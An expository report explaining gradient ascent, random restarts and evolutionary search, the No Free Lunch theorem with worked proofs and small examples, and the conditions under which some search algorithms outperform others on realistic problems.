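# The No Free Lunch theorem for search, and when evolutionary search outperforms repeated stochastic gradient ascent

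## What are gradient ascent, random restarts and evolutionary search?

Gradient ascent, random restarts and evolutionary search are general methods for finding good solutions to a problem. They are typically used when you can score any proposed solution but cannot calculate a good one directly (Luke, 2013, *Essentials of Metaheuristics*). For example, an engineer who wants a wing with little drag may have a simulator that gives the drag of any shape. A haulage firm can add up the length of any delivery route, but has far too many possible routes to check them all.

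All three methods try answers and use the results to choose what to try next. They differ in which results they use and how much they keep. None of them is best in general. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) describes the No Free Lunch theorem as showing that all search algorithms perform equally well on average across every possible way of scoring a fixed set of answers. One method can therefore beat another only on particular kinds of problem, and identifying those kinds requires an exact description of the problem and of each method.

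### The parts of a search problem

A *candidate* is one possible answer, and the *search space* is the set of all candidates. The *objective function*, f, gives each candidate x a score f(x). An *evaluation* finds the score of one candidate, for example by running the wing simulator once. In *black-box search*, evaluations are the only source of information about f.

In this report, the goal is to maximise a score. Researchers who work on evolutionary methods usually call the score *fitness*, while those in machine learning and engineering more often minimise a *cost* or *loss*. As Weissmann (2026) notes in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, maximising f is the same problem as minimising −f.

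To describe climbing, we also need to know which candidates are next to each other. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel, 2025) defines a *landscape* as the combination of the search space, the objective function, and a rule that gives the *neighbours* of each candidate. For strings of zeros and ones, the usual rule makes two strings neighbours if they differ in exactly one position, so the neighbours of 1011 are 0011, 1111, 1001 and 1010. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the imagery of peaks and valleys in 1932 to picture evolution.

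One small landscape can illustrate all three methods. Its candidates are the numbers from 0 to 12, and it has the scores below at the whole numbers, with straight lines in between. A point's neighbours are the points within a small distance of it.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

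The landscape has peaks at 2, 6 and 11, with scores of 5, 9 and 6. Each is a *local maximum*, a candidate that no neighbour outscores. Only the peak at 6 is also the *global maximum*, which no candidate outscores.

The *basin* of a local maximum is the set of starting points from which local search ends there. *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes* (Tanaka, Takadama and Sato, 2026) defines basins using a local search that moves to the best neighbour of the current point and stops when no neighbour is better. On the small landscape, the valleys at 4 and 8 separate three basins, each 4 units wide. Local search can reach the global maximum only if it starts in that maximum's basin.

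Whether a candidate is a local maximum depends on the neighbour rule as well as on the scores. Suppose the candidates are only the thirteen whole numbers, written as four-digit binary strings, and two candidates are neighbours if their strings differ in one digit. With the same scores as before, 2 (0010) is no longer a local maximum, because its neighbour 6 (0110) has a higher score of 9. But 12 (1100) becomes one, because its only neighbours in range are 4 and 8, which both score lower.

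### Stochastic gradient ascent

When the candidates are points in a continuous space, f usually has a slope at each point. With many coordinates, the slope becomes the *gradient*, a list of the rates at which f rises as each coordinate increases. The gradient points in the direction of steepest climb. *Stochastic* gradient ascent uses a noisy estimate instead of the exact gradient. For example, if f is an average over a million data records, one can estimate the gradient from a random hundred of them.

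*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives the standard algorithm for minimising. Reversing the sign to maximise gives the following algorithm.

1. Choose a starting point.
2. Draw a random sample, and compute from it an estimate of the gradient at the current point.
3. Choose a step size (in machine learning, the *learning rate*).
4. Move the current point by the step size times the estimated gradient.
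5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the current point.

Each step uses only the gradient estimate at the current point, so the basic method does not need the score. After each move it discards the old point and the old estimate. Variants with *momentum* keep a weighted sum of earlier estimates, in which older ones count less, but these all come from the same run.

A run on the small landscape starts at 0.4, with a step size of 0.25. The true slope between 0 and 2 is 2, and the slope estimates vary around that value.

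| Position | True slope | Estimated slope | Move | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 | +0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 1.6 | +0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 2 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.9 | 2 | 2.4 | +0.6 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | −2 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The fourth move overshoots the peak and the fifth returns to it, at a score of 5. If the run continued with the same step size, it would fluctuate around 2, which is why practitioners often shrink the step size over time. It would be unlikely to leave the hill, because jumping from 2 past the valley at 4 in one move would require an estimated slope of more than 8, which is four times the true slope.

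A function of bit strings has no slope, and for many simulators the slope can't be computed. In these cases, *hill climbing* does a similar job using only scores. It makes a small random change to the current candidate, evaluates the result, and keeps it if it scores higher.

### Random restarts

The simplest remedy for a run that ends on the wrong hill is to start again somewhere else.

1. Draw a starting point at random from the whole search space.
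2. Run a local search from it, such as gradient ascent or hill climbing, until it stops.
3. Evaluate the end point. If it beats the best so far, record it and its score.
4. Go back to step 1 until the budget runs out, then return the recorded point.

The run from 0.4 ended at 2, with a score of 5. Suppose the second run starts at 10, where the true slope is 1, and gets the estimates 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8. It moves through 10.3, 10.5 and 10.8 to 11, and scores 6. A third run starts at 7.5, where the true slope is −3. Estimates of −3.2 and −2.8 move it to 6.7 and then to 6, the global maximum, with a score of 9. The three runs used eleven slope estimates and three evaluations in total.

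It took a little luck for the third start to land in the middle basin. Each basin covers a third of the line, so a random start lands in the middle one with probability 1/3. Three random starts all miss it with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%.

Between runs, the procedure keeps the best end point and its score, and discards the paths, the slopes and the positions of the lower peaks. Each start therefore begins an independent search, as *A Review on Single-Problem Multi-Attempt Heuristic Optimization* (2025) describes it, so the starts can run in parallel on separate machines.

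Random restarts waste evaluations. *MSC-CMA-ES* (2026) identifies two sources of waste in the usual restarts of CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and reshapes it as it goes. Each restart uses evaluations to shrink a distribution as wide as the whole domain down to fine local detail, and later restarts fall into basins that earlier ones have already exhausted. On the small landscape, the second start has a one-in-three chance of landing in the same basin as the first. Some multi-start methods carry information from one run to the next. *A Review on Single-Problem Multi-Attempt Heuristic Optimization* covers one that updates a probability distribution over starting points after every run.

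### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a *population* of several candidates and makes new candidates out of the better ones. *The Basics*, a chapter of a textbook on evolving neural networks, breaks the family into common parts that fit together like this:

1. Draw a population of random candidates and evaluate each one.
2. Selection: choose parents, favouring higher scores.
3. Recombination, or *crossover*: make each child from parts of two parents.
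4. Mutation: change each child slightly at random.
5. Evaluate the children and let them replace some or all of the old population.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the best candidate found.

One pass through steps 2 to 5 is a *generation*.

Selection and crossover each come in several versions. *Truncation selection* takes the top fraction of the population as parents. *Tournament selection* draws a few candidates at random and picks the best. On bit strings, *one-point crossover* cuts both parents at the same random place and swaps the tails. For example, cutting 11110000 and 00001111 in the middle gives 11111111 and 00000000. *Uniform crossover* takes each bit from either parent with equal chance. If every member of the population has a 0 in some position, crossover cannot produce a 1 there, but mutation can.

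*Genetic algorithms*, which John Holland introduced in the 1970s, classically represent candidate solutions as strings and use crossover. *Evolution strategies*, which began with Ingo Rechenberg, represent them as lists of real numbers and rely mainly on mutation. A (μ+λ) evolution strategy makes λ children from μ parents and keeps the best μ of parents and children combined, while a (μ,λ) strategy keeps only the best μ children. The (1+1) strategy, with one parent and one child, no longer has a population and is a form of hill climbing, as *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) points out.

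An evolutionary algorithm uses the scores of the whole population and the positions of the parents, and does not need a gradient. With truncation or tournament selection, only the order of the scores matters. Selection discards the losing candidates, along with the evidence they gave about where not to look. *The Basics* treats this as a weakness, and some newer evolution strategies use both good and bad candidates to estimate an uphill direction. The members of a population affect one another, unlike hill climbers run in parallel. Selection shifts evaluations from poor candidates to good ones elsewhere, and recombination can produce a child far from both its parents.

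On the small landscape, the example uses a population of four. The two highest scorers become parents, and each child is the midpoint of the parents plus a small random shift. The two children replace the two lowest scorers. Scores are in brackets.

| Generation | Population | Parents | Midpoint | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 (4.0), 3.5 (2.0), 8.5 (3.5), 10.5 (5.5) | 1.5 and 10.5 | 6.0 | 6.6 (7.2), 5.2 (5.8) |
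| 1 | 1.5 (4.0), 10.5 (5.5), 6.6 (7.2), 5.2 (5.8) | 6.6 and 5.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 (8.7), 5.6 (7.4) |
| 2 | 6.6 (7.2), 5.2 (5.8), 6.1 (8.7), 5.6 (7.4) | | | |

After eight evaluations the best score is 8.7, although no member of the first population lay in the middle basin. Gradient ascent from the same four points would have ended at 2, 2, 11 and 11, with a best score of 6. Recombination reached the highest hill because the midpoint between a candidate on the left hill and one on the right hill happened to lie on it. By generation 2 the population has no members on the outer hills, and it could return to them only through an unusually large mutation.

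Suppose the left peak is raised to 9 and the middle one lowered to 5, while the valleys, the right peak and the four starting points stay the same. The parents are again 1.5 and 10.5, and 1.5 now scores 7. Their children at 6.6 and 5.2 score 4.4 and 3.4, so the same two parents are selected in the next generation and in every one after it. Each child starts from 6 and would need a mutation of more than 3 units to beat either parent, so the best score stays at 7. Gradient ascent from the same points, with small enough steps, reaches the peak of 9 because 1.5 is on its slope.

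### Counting effort in evaluations

The effort these methods use is usually compared by counting evaluations. *COCO* (2016), the documentation of a platform for benchmarking black-box optimisers, gives the main reason: processor time depends on the programming language, the coding style and the machine, but the number of evaluations does not. Generations make a poor unit because producing more children in each generation usually reduces the number of generations but makes each one more work. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) counts evaluations for this reason.

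The number of evaluations depends on how we count gradients. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) groups evaluations of the score and of the gradient as "fundamental evaluations", meaning any call that brings in basic information about the problem. If each slope estimate counts as one evaluation, the three restarted runs above used 14. If each slope estimate takes two evaluations, one on either side of the current point, they used 25. The evolutionary run used eight under both conventions.

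The number of evaluations is a good proxy for running time when each evaluation is slow, and *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) gives physical experiments and long simulations as examples. It is misleading when most of the time goes to other work, or when the time per step differs between methods. A hill climber on delivery routes may replace two legs of a 1,000-stop round trip with two others and update the length with four additions and subtractions, while a method that builds a whole new route has to add up 1,000 distances. Each counts as one evaluation. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) makes the same point about children that closely resemble candidates already scored, and about programs that look up stored scores. Similarly, a stochastic gradient step that uses a hundred records out of a million processes one ten-thousandth of the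 data that a full evaluation needs.

A search method can also spend more computing time choosing candidates than evaluating them. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to pick the next candidate, which takes a lot of computing. *Time Efficiency in Optimization with a Bayesian-Evolutionary Algorithm* (2020) compared it with an evolutionary algorithm on the Griewank function, a standard test landscape with many local optima. Bayesian optimisation reached a better score in fewer evaluations, but the evolutionary algorithm needed a fraction of the computing time.

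The remedy is to record evaluation time and overhead separately, then calculate the total for however long an evaluation takes in practice. Suppose one method needs 100 evaluations with 10 seconds of overhead each, and another needs 1,000 with 0.01 seconds each. If an evaluation takes t seconds, the totals are 100(t + 10) and 1,000(t + 0.01) seconds. These are equal at t = 1.1, so the first method finishes sooner only when an evaluation takes longer than 1.1 seconds.

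## What does the No Free Lunch theorem say, and why is it true?

On the small landscape, the evolutionary run found a higher score than gradient ascent, but a lower one after the heights of two peaks changed. The No Free Lunch theorem extends this kind of reversal to every pair of search methods. David Wolpert and William Macready introduced the theorem in a 1995 technical report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, and published it in a journal in 1997 as *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

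### The statement

The theorem concerns a finite search space X and a finite set Y of possible scores. An objective function f gives each candidate in X one score from Y, so there are |Y|^|X| possible functions, where |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the two sets. For example, if the candidates are the thirteen whole numbers from 0 to 12 and the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 9, there are 9¹³ possible functions, or about 2.5 trillion. The small landscape, restricted to its whole-number points, is one of them.

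Any search on a digital computer meets the finiteness condition, because the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Functions on the real number line don't meet it, and for these, Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014) found in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* that equal performance holds only in a few extreme cases.

An algorithm, a, is a rule that uses the candidates evaluated so far and their scores to pick the next candidate. It must never pick the same candidate twice, and we assume for now that it uses no random numbers. After m evaluations, it has produced a sequence of m scores, d. Hill climbing and genetic algorithms both fit this description. So does *simulated annealing*, a form of hill climbing that sometimes accepts a worse candidate.

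P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a produces the sequence d in its first m evaluations of f. Without random numbers, this is either 0 or 1. The theorem is that, for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ and any sequence d,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over all |Y|^|X| functions. In other words, both algorithms produce d on the same number of functions, though not necessarily on the same functions.

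Any performance measure that depends only on the observed scores therefore has the same average for every algorithm. The measure could be the best score found, the average score, or the number of evaluations before the first score of 9. The 1995 report stated the theorem for the number of times each score occurs, while the 1997 paper used the whole sequence of scores.

### Eight functions, and the general count

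The smallest interesting case has three candidates, A, B and C, and two possible scores, 0 and 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. Two algorithms each make two evaluations. The first always evaluates A and then B. The second evaluates A, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0.

| A | B | C | Scores from the fixed order | Scores from the reactive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
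| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible sequences appears exactly twice in each column. The algorithms produce different sequences on the second and third functions, but these differences cancel out. If the goal is to find a 1, both algorithms succeed on six of the eight functions.

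The general proof counts functions in the same way. For any algorithm and any sequence of m scores, y₁ to y_m, it counts the functions that make the algorithm produce that sequence.

1. The algorithm's first candidate, x₁, is the same for every function, because the algorithm has no scores to react to yet. The function must therefore have f(x₁) = y₁.
2. Given the score y₁, the rule determines the second candidate, x₂. The function must have f(x₂) = y₂.
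3. The same reasoning applies up to the last evaluation, so the sequence fixes the function's scores at m different candidates.
4. The other |X| − m candidates can have any scores at all, which leaves |Y|^(|X|−m) functions.

This number is the same for every algorithm, which proves the theorem. In the eight-function example it is 2^(3−2) = 2. For three evaluations on the thirteen whole numbers it is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion functions for each sequence of three scores.

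The proof uses both of the theorem's main conditions. Step 3 requires the m candidates to be different, because a repeated candidate's score is already fixed. Step 4 requires the set to contain every function, so that every combination of the remaining scores occurs.

The theorem also holds for algorithms that use random numbers. If we draw all of an algorithm's random numbers before the search begins, the algorithm becomes deterministic, and the count applies to it. Since the count is the same for every possible draw, it is also the same on average.

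The result also simplifies some calculations that look hard, such as the fraction of the 2.5 trillion functions on which a particular genetic algorithm finds a 9 within three distinct evaluations. The fraction is the same for every algorithm, so we can calculate it for one that evaluates 0, 1 and 2 in order. That algorithm misses on (8/9)³ of the functions, so it finds a 9 on about 30% of them. After ten evaluations, the fraction is about 69%.

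Wolpert and Macready propose this kind of calculation as a benchmark. If a method's best score on a real problem rises no faster than these figures, the method is doing no better than any method would on a function chosen at random.

### Why climbing and descending tie

Averaged over all functions, a hill climber is no better than a hill descender at finding high scores, though most people expect it to be.

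Suppose both algorithms have evaluated 8 and 7 on the thirteen-number line and found scores of 3 and 6 respectively, as on the small landscape. The score rises towards the left, so the climber goes on to 6, while the descender turns back and evaluates 9. Among all the functions with those two scores, each of the nine possible scores occurs equally often at 6, and the same is true at 9. On the small landscape f(6) = 9 and f(9) = 4, so the climber does better by 5 points. But the full set also contains a function that is identical except that f(6) = 4 and f(9) = 9, where the descender does better by 5 points.

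We expect climbing to work because we picture landscapes where neighbouring candidates have similar scores. Very few of the 2.5 trillion functions are like that. Choosing one of the 2.5 trillion at random is the same as rolling a nine-sided die separately for each candidate's score, so the rise from 3 to 6 gives no information about the next score.

Toussaint's lecture slides, *No Free Lunch* (2024), give a three-line proof based on this independence. If each candidate's score is an independent draw from the same distribution, then the next score has that distribution whatever the algorithm has done so far. Toussaint calls the original proof overly complicated and the result "an almost trivial theorem", and says that the hard part is interpreting it.

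The tie also holds for more elaborate strategies. According to the 1995 report, a scheme that keeps only the worst members of each generation ties on average with one that keeps the best, as long as we judge both by all the candidates they have evaluated. Methods that adjust their own strategy during the search also do no better on average, because the adjustment is part of the rule for choosing candidates.

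Wolpert and Macready also proved a counterpart that fixes the function and averages over algorithms. Suppose you run two algorithms on a problem for a while, then continue with only one of them. Averaged over all pairs of algorithms, continuing with the one that has found the better score gives the same later results as continuing with the other. This is because many algorithms make the same choices up to that point and then continue in every possible way. A good record therefore predicts good results only if there is some known connection between how the algorithm has searched so far and how it will search next.

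Two algorithms can tie on average even if one wins more often, because a few large wins can balance many small losses. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that an algorithm loses on "as many" functions as it wins on only if we weight each win and loss by its size.

In *No Free Lunch*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1997 paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian argue that by showing an algorithm wins on a set of benchmark tests, "you are actually proving it's worse" on the problems outside the set. This is correct, but the loss may be tiny. Suppose one method beats another by the maximum of 8 points on each of ten test functions from the 2.5 trillion. The second method must then gain 80 points in total on the rest, an average of about 0.00000000003 points per function. If the problems people care about resemble the ten tests, the loss doesn't affect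 them.

### Culberson's adversary

*On the Futility of Blind Search* (Culberson, 1996) gives another proof using an *adversary*, a standard tool of computer science. An adversary is an imaginary opponent who answers an algorithm's queries and may make up the answers along the way.

Culberson starts with a scene from the film *UHF*, in which a blind man on a park bench gives a Rubik's cube a random twist, shows it to his friend and asks "Is this it?" His friend says no, and he twists it again. A black-box search algorithm is in much the same position.

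Now suppose an adversary replaces the friend. When the algorithm submits a new candidate, the adversary picks a score at random and writes it down. If the algorithm resubmits a candidate, the adversary repeats the recorded score. Because the adversary ignores the candidate when choosing a new score, every algorithm faces the same distribution of new scores, however it chooses its candidates.

This procedure is equivalent to choosing a function at random before the search begins. Each candidate gets an independent, uniformly random score either way, and the search isn't affected by when the adversary draws it.

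Suppose instead that the adversary can't give two candidates the same score, so it picks each new score at random from those not yet used. The scores still don't depend on the algorithm's choices, so all algorithms still tie. The tie therefore also holds for some smaller sets of functions. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when all the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms tie exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that reassigning a function's scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set.

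Culberson uses the stricter rule to show how little any algorithm can achieve across all functions. An algorithm that makes k evaluations finds the best string of n zeros and ones on at most a fraction k/2ⁿ of the functions that give each of the 2ⁿ strings a different score. With strings of 100 digits and a million evaluations, that is fewer than one function in 10²⁴.

The same reasoning applies to changes of representation. Rewriting the whole numbers as binary strings changed which points on the small landscape were local maxima, so a good encoding can help on one function. But re-encoding every possible function only reorders the set of functions, so it doesn't change any algorithm's average performance over that set.

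### Performance as an inner product

The sum in the theorem gives every function the same weight. In practice some functions are more likely than others. Let P(f) be the probability that the problem we face is f. The probability that algorithm a produces the sequence d is then

P(d | m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) P(f).

This is an *inner product*, which means we multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. Each list has one entry for every function. One list describes only the algorithm and the other only the problems.

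In the eight-function example, an algorithm fails to find a 1 when it produces the sequence 0, 0. The table below shows the two algorithms' lists for that sequence, followed by two possible distributions over problems. The first distribution is uniform. In the second, A, B and C lie in a row and neighbours tend to have similar scores, so the two functions on which B differs from both its neighbours are less likely than the rest.

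| Scores of A, B, C | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order produces 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reactive order produces 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Similar neighbours | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

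Under the uniform distribution, both algorithms fail with probability 0.25. Under the second distribution, the fixed order fails with probability 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, and the reactive order with probability 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. The reactive order does better because a 0 at A makes a 0 at its neighbour B more likely, and the reactive order then checks C instead of B.

We can also picture each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per function. By the theorem, the lists of all algorithms for a given sequence contain the same number of 1s, so their arrows have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal of the space. The arrows therefore lie on a cone around the diagonal, at an angle of 60 degrees in the example. A uniform distribution over problems points along the diagonal, so it is equally close to every arrow. If the distribution tilts away from the diagonal, some arrows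 are closer to it than others, and their algorithms are more likely to produce the sequence.

Wolpert argues that the theorem still matters when the distribution is not uniform, and treats the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool rather than a description of the world. A non-uniform distribution can favour either algorithm. If we swap the names of B and C in the second distribution, for example, the fixed order fails with probability 0.20 and the reactive order with probability 0.30. More generally, if one algorithm does better than another over some set of distributions, it does correspondingly worse over all the others. So to justify choosing an algorithm, you need to know what structure real problems have, not just that they have some, and choose an algorithm that fits it.

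Wolpert's example of a good fit is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Thousands of person-years of research have presumably produced algorithms that match the problems researchers in the field care about, but nobody obtained them by writing down P(f) and solving for the best algorithm. Wolpert and Macready acknowledge that even finding a plausible P(f) is often difficult, and that going from a distribution to the best algorithm for it is difficult too.

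### What the theorem leaves out

Real search methods often evaluate the same candidate more than once. For example, a hill climber that makes random changes may undo a change and return to a candidate it has already scored. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations, which amounts to replacing each method with a version that skips its repeats, and the theorem holds for those versions.

If we count every evaluation, including repeats, methods can differ even on average. Suppose an algorithm picks A, B or C at random each time and does not remember its earlier picks. Its second evaluation repeats the first with probability 1/3, so over the eight functions it finds a 1 within two evaluations with probability 2/3, compared with 3/4 for an algorithm that never repeats. Keeping a record of past candidates therefore helps on average over all eight functions, provided that storing and checking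 the record takes little time and memory.

The tie also depends on judging a search by everything it has evaluated. The 1995 report contrasts this with judging a population by its current generation. By the second measure, copying good candidates into the next generation beats copying bad ones on any function, because the good ones have higher scores. Wolpert and Macready use the distinction to argue that the success of natural selection is not evidence that it searches efficiently, since we see the organisms alive now but have no record of how well other strategies would have done.

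The theorem also does not account for computing time or cover methods that use more than the scores of complete candidates. Wolpert and Macready exclude *branch and bound*, which builds a solution piece by piece and uses the costs of partial solutions to rule out whole groups of candidates. Gradient ascent is a black-box method covered by the theorem if it estimates a slope from the scores of two nearby points, but not if it calculates the slope from a formula for f, because the theorem's algorithms do not have that information.

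The theorem compares averages, so two algorithms with equal averages can still differ in the largest margin by which each loses to the other. One algorithm might beat another by a wide margin on a single function and lose to it only narrowly on several others. Wolpert and Macready call this a *head-to-head minimax* distinction and prove by example that it can occur.

A version of their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and scores of 1, 2 and 3. Each algorithm makes two evaluations.

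- The first algorithm starts at A. It goes to B if it finds a 1 or a 2, and to C if it finds a 3.
- The second algorithm starts at B. It goes to C if it finds a 2, and to A otherwise.

The performance measure gives 2 points for finding a 2 and a 3, no points for finding a 1 and a 2, and 1 point for anything else. When A, B and C have values 1, 2 and 3, the first algorithm finds a 1 and a 2 and the second finds a 2 and a 3, so the second wins by 2 points. This is the only one of the 27 functions on which either algorithm wins by 2 points. The second also wins by 1 point on three functions, the first wins by 1 point on five, and they tie on the other eighteen. Each algorithm's winning margins add up to 5 points, so their total scores are equal, as the theorem requires, but someone who wanted to avoid losing by 2 points would choose the second.

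The performance measure in this example is artificial, and Wolpert and Macready did not know whether such a distinction could arise when the measure is the best score found. They proved that it cannot arise while the two algorithms have evaluated no candidates in common, as with two hill climbers that start far apart, before their paths overlap.

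## Does the theorem apply to real problems?

The functions that come up in practice, such as those that score delivery routes or wing designs, are a tiny part of all possible functions. Nobody needs a search method that works on all 2.5 trillion functions from the thirteen-number line. Whether search methods still tie on a smaller set depends on which functions it contains.

### The exact condition for a tie

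In 2001, Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley proved that when all functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms tie under every performance measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This is the *sharpened* No Free Lunch theorem.

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and 100 stands for the function that gives A a 1 and the others a 0. The set {100, 010, 001} is closed under permutation because it contains every way to assign one 1 and two 0s to the candidates. The table shows how many evaluations it takes to find the 1.

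| Order of evaluation | 100 | 010 | 001 | Average over all three | Average without 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

Every order takes two evaluations on average over the full set. An algorithm that reacts to scores can't improve on this, because it sees only 0s until it finds the 1. If we drop 001, the set is no longer closed, and it is better to leave C until last. Igel and Toussaint's general formula for the average on a closed set is (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations, where n is the number of candidates with the best score. Here it gives 4/2 = 2.

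Closure produces a tie because, as with Culberson's stricter adversary, the next score doesn't depend on which candidate the algorithm picks. Without closure, some arrangements of the scores are missing. Suppose the performance measure gives one point for seeing the scores 1, 0, 0 in that order. An algorithm that checks A, B, C in order gets the point on 100. One that checks C, A, B could get it only on 001, which is no longer in the set.

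That measure is artificial, and under a more natural one the algorithms may still tie on a set that isn't closed. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) add in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that under some measures all fixed orders tie while algorithms that react to scores differ. For example, suppose A, B and C score either 1, 2, 3 or 2, 3, 1 or 3, 1, 2. These are only three of the six possible arrangements, so the set isn't closed. If we judge by the best score after two evaluations, every fixed order finds the 3 on two of the functions and only a 2 on the third, an average of 2.67. An algorithm that starts at A, then goes to C after a 1 and to B after a 2, finds the 3 every time. On all six arrangements it would average 2.67, like every other algorithm.

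### How rare closed sets are

A closed set includes either all or none of the functions that share the same collection of scores. With three candidates and scores of 0 and 1, there are four possible collections, with zero, one, two or three 1s. A closed set can include or exclude the functions with each collection, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 nonempty closed sets. The eight possible functions form 2⁸ − 1 = 255 nonempty sets, so about 6% of them are closed.

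Igel and Toussaint proved the general count in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. With |X| candidate solutions and |Y| possible scores, there are C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|) collections of scores, and the number of closed sets is 2 to that power, minus 1. For strings of three binary digits with scores of 0 and 1, there are 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷ sets of functions. For the thirteen-number line, there are 203,490 collections but 2.5 trillion functions, so roughly 1 in 2 to the power of 2.5 trillion sets is closed.

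These counts apply to a set of functions picked at random, but people don't choose real problems that way. Igel and Toussaint acknowledge that the number of closed sets still grows quickly with the size of the search space, and that those sets might be the ones that matter in practice.

They also extended the theorem to functions that are not equally likely. All algorithms tie exactly when any two functions with the same collection of scores have the same probability, so they can tie even on a very uneven distribution. For example, all algorithms tie if 000 has probability 0.5, each function with one 1 has 0.1, each function with two 1s has 0.05, and 111 has 0.05. The algorithms don't tie on the earlier distribution with similar neighbours, where 010 had probability 0.05 and 100 had 0.15. Igel and Toussaint show that a distribution picked at random meets their condition with probability zero,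 but this result has the same weakness as the count of closed sets.

### Neighbours with similar scores

A better reason to expect some algorithms to outperform others on real problems is that neighbouring candidates usually have similar scores. Igel and Toussaint proved that limiting the difference between neighbours' scores breaks closure under permutation, provided the limit is smaller than the largest difference between any two scores of the same function. On the small landscape, the scores of neighbouring whole numbers differ by at most 4. If we swap the scores of 0 and 5, then 5 scores 1 and its neighbour 6 scores 9, a difference of 8. The set of functions whose neighbours differ by at most 4 contains the original landscape but not the swapped one, so it isn't closed.

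A function on strings of n binary digits can have up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ local maxima. For example, the function that equals 1 on strings with an even number of 1s and 0 on all others has that many. If the problems in some field never have that many local maxima, the set of those problems also isn't closed.

About 125 billion of the 2.5 trillion functions, or 5%, have no step larger than 4. Suppose again that a climber and a descender have both found a score of 3 at point 8 and a score of 6 at point 7. The climber evaluates point 6 next, and the descender evaluates point 9. Over all functions, the expected score is 5 for both. Over the functions within the step limit, the climber's next score lies between 2 and 9 and averages 5.35, while the descender's lies between 1 and 7 and averages 4.24.

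The reverse rule, that neighbours must differ by at least 3 points, also breaks closure. Under it, the climber's next score can only be 1, 2, 3 or 9, and the descender's can only be 6, 7, 8 or 9. So whether a broken tie favours climbing depends on the kind of structure that broke it.

Wallace and Aleti (2020), in *The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search*, looked for the structure that makes local search work on practical problems. They began with the fact that good solutions usually become rarer as scores improve. This property alone doesn't explain why local search works, because reassigning scores among candidates doesn't change how many candidates have each score. The set of all functions with this property is therefore closed under permutation, so the No Free Lunch theorem applies and all search algorithms perform equally well on average over the set.

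They then also assumed that neighbours tend to have similar scores. This often holds because many objective functions are sums of many terms, and a small change to a candidate affects only a few of them. Suppose a problem has 100 true-or-false variables, and the score is the number of conditions met, where each condition involves three variables. Switching one variable affects only about 3% of the conditions.

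The two assumptions together give local search an advantage, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the current candidate is already good. Of all candidates, 20% have scores close to its own, and 10% of those are better. The other 80% have scores further away, and 1% of those are better. A random candidate is then better than the current one with probability 0.02 + 0.008, or 2.8%. Now suppose that 90% of the current candidate's neighbours have scores close to its own, and that the percentage of better candidates within each group stays the same. A random neighbour is then better with probability 0.09 + 0.001, or 9.1%.

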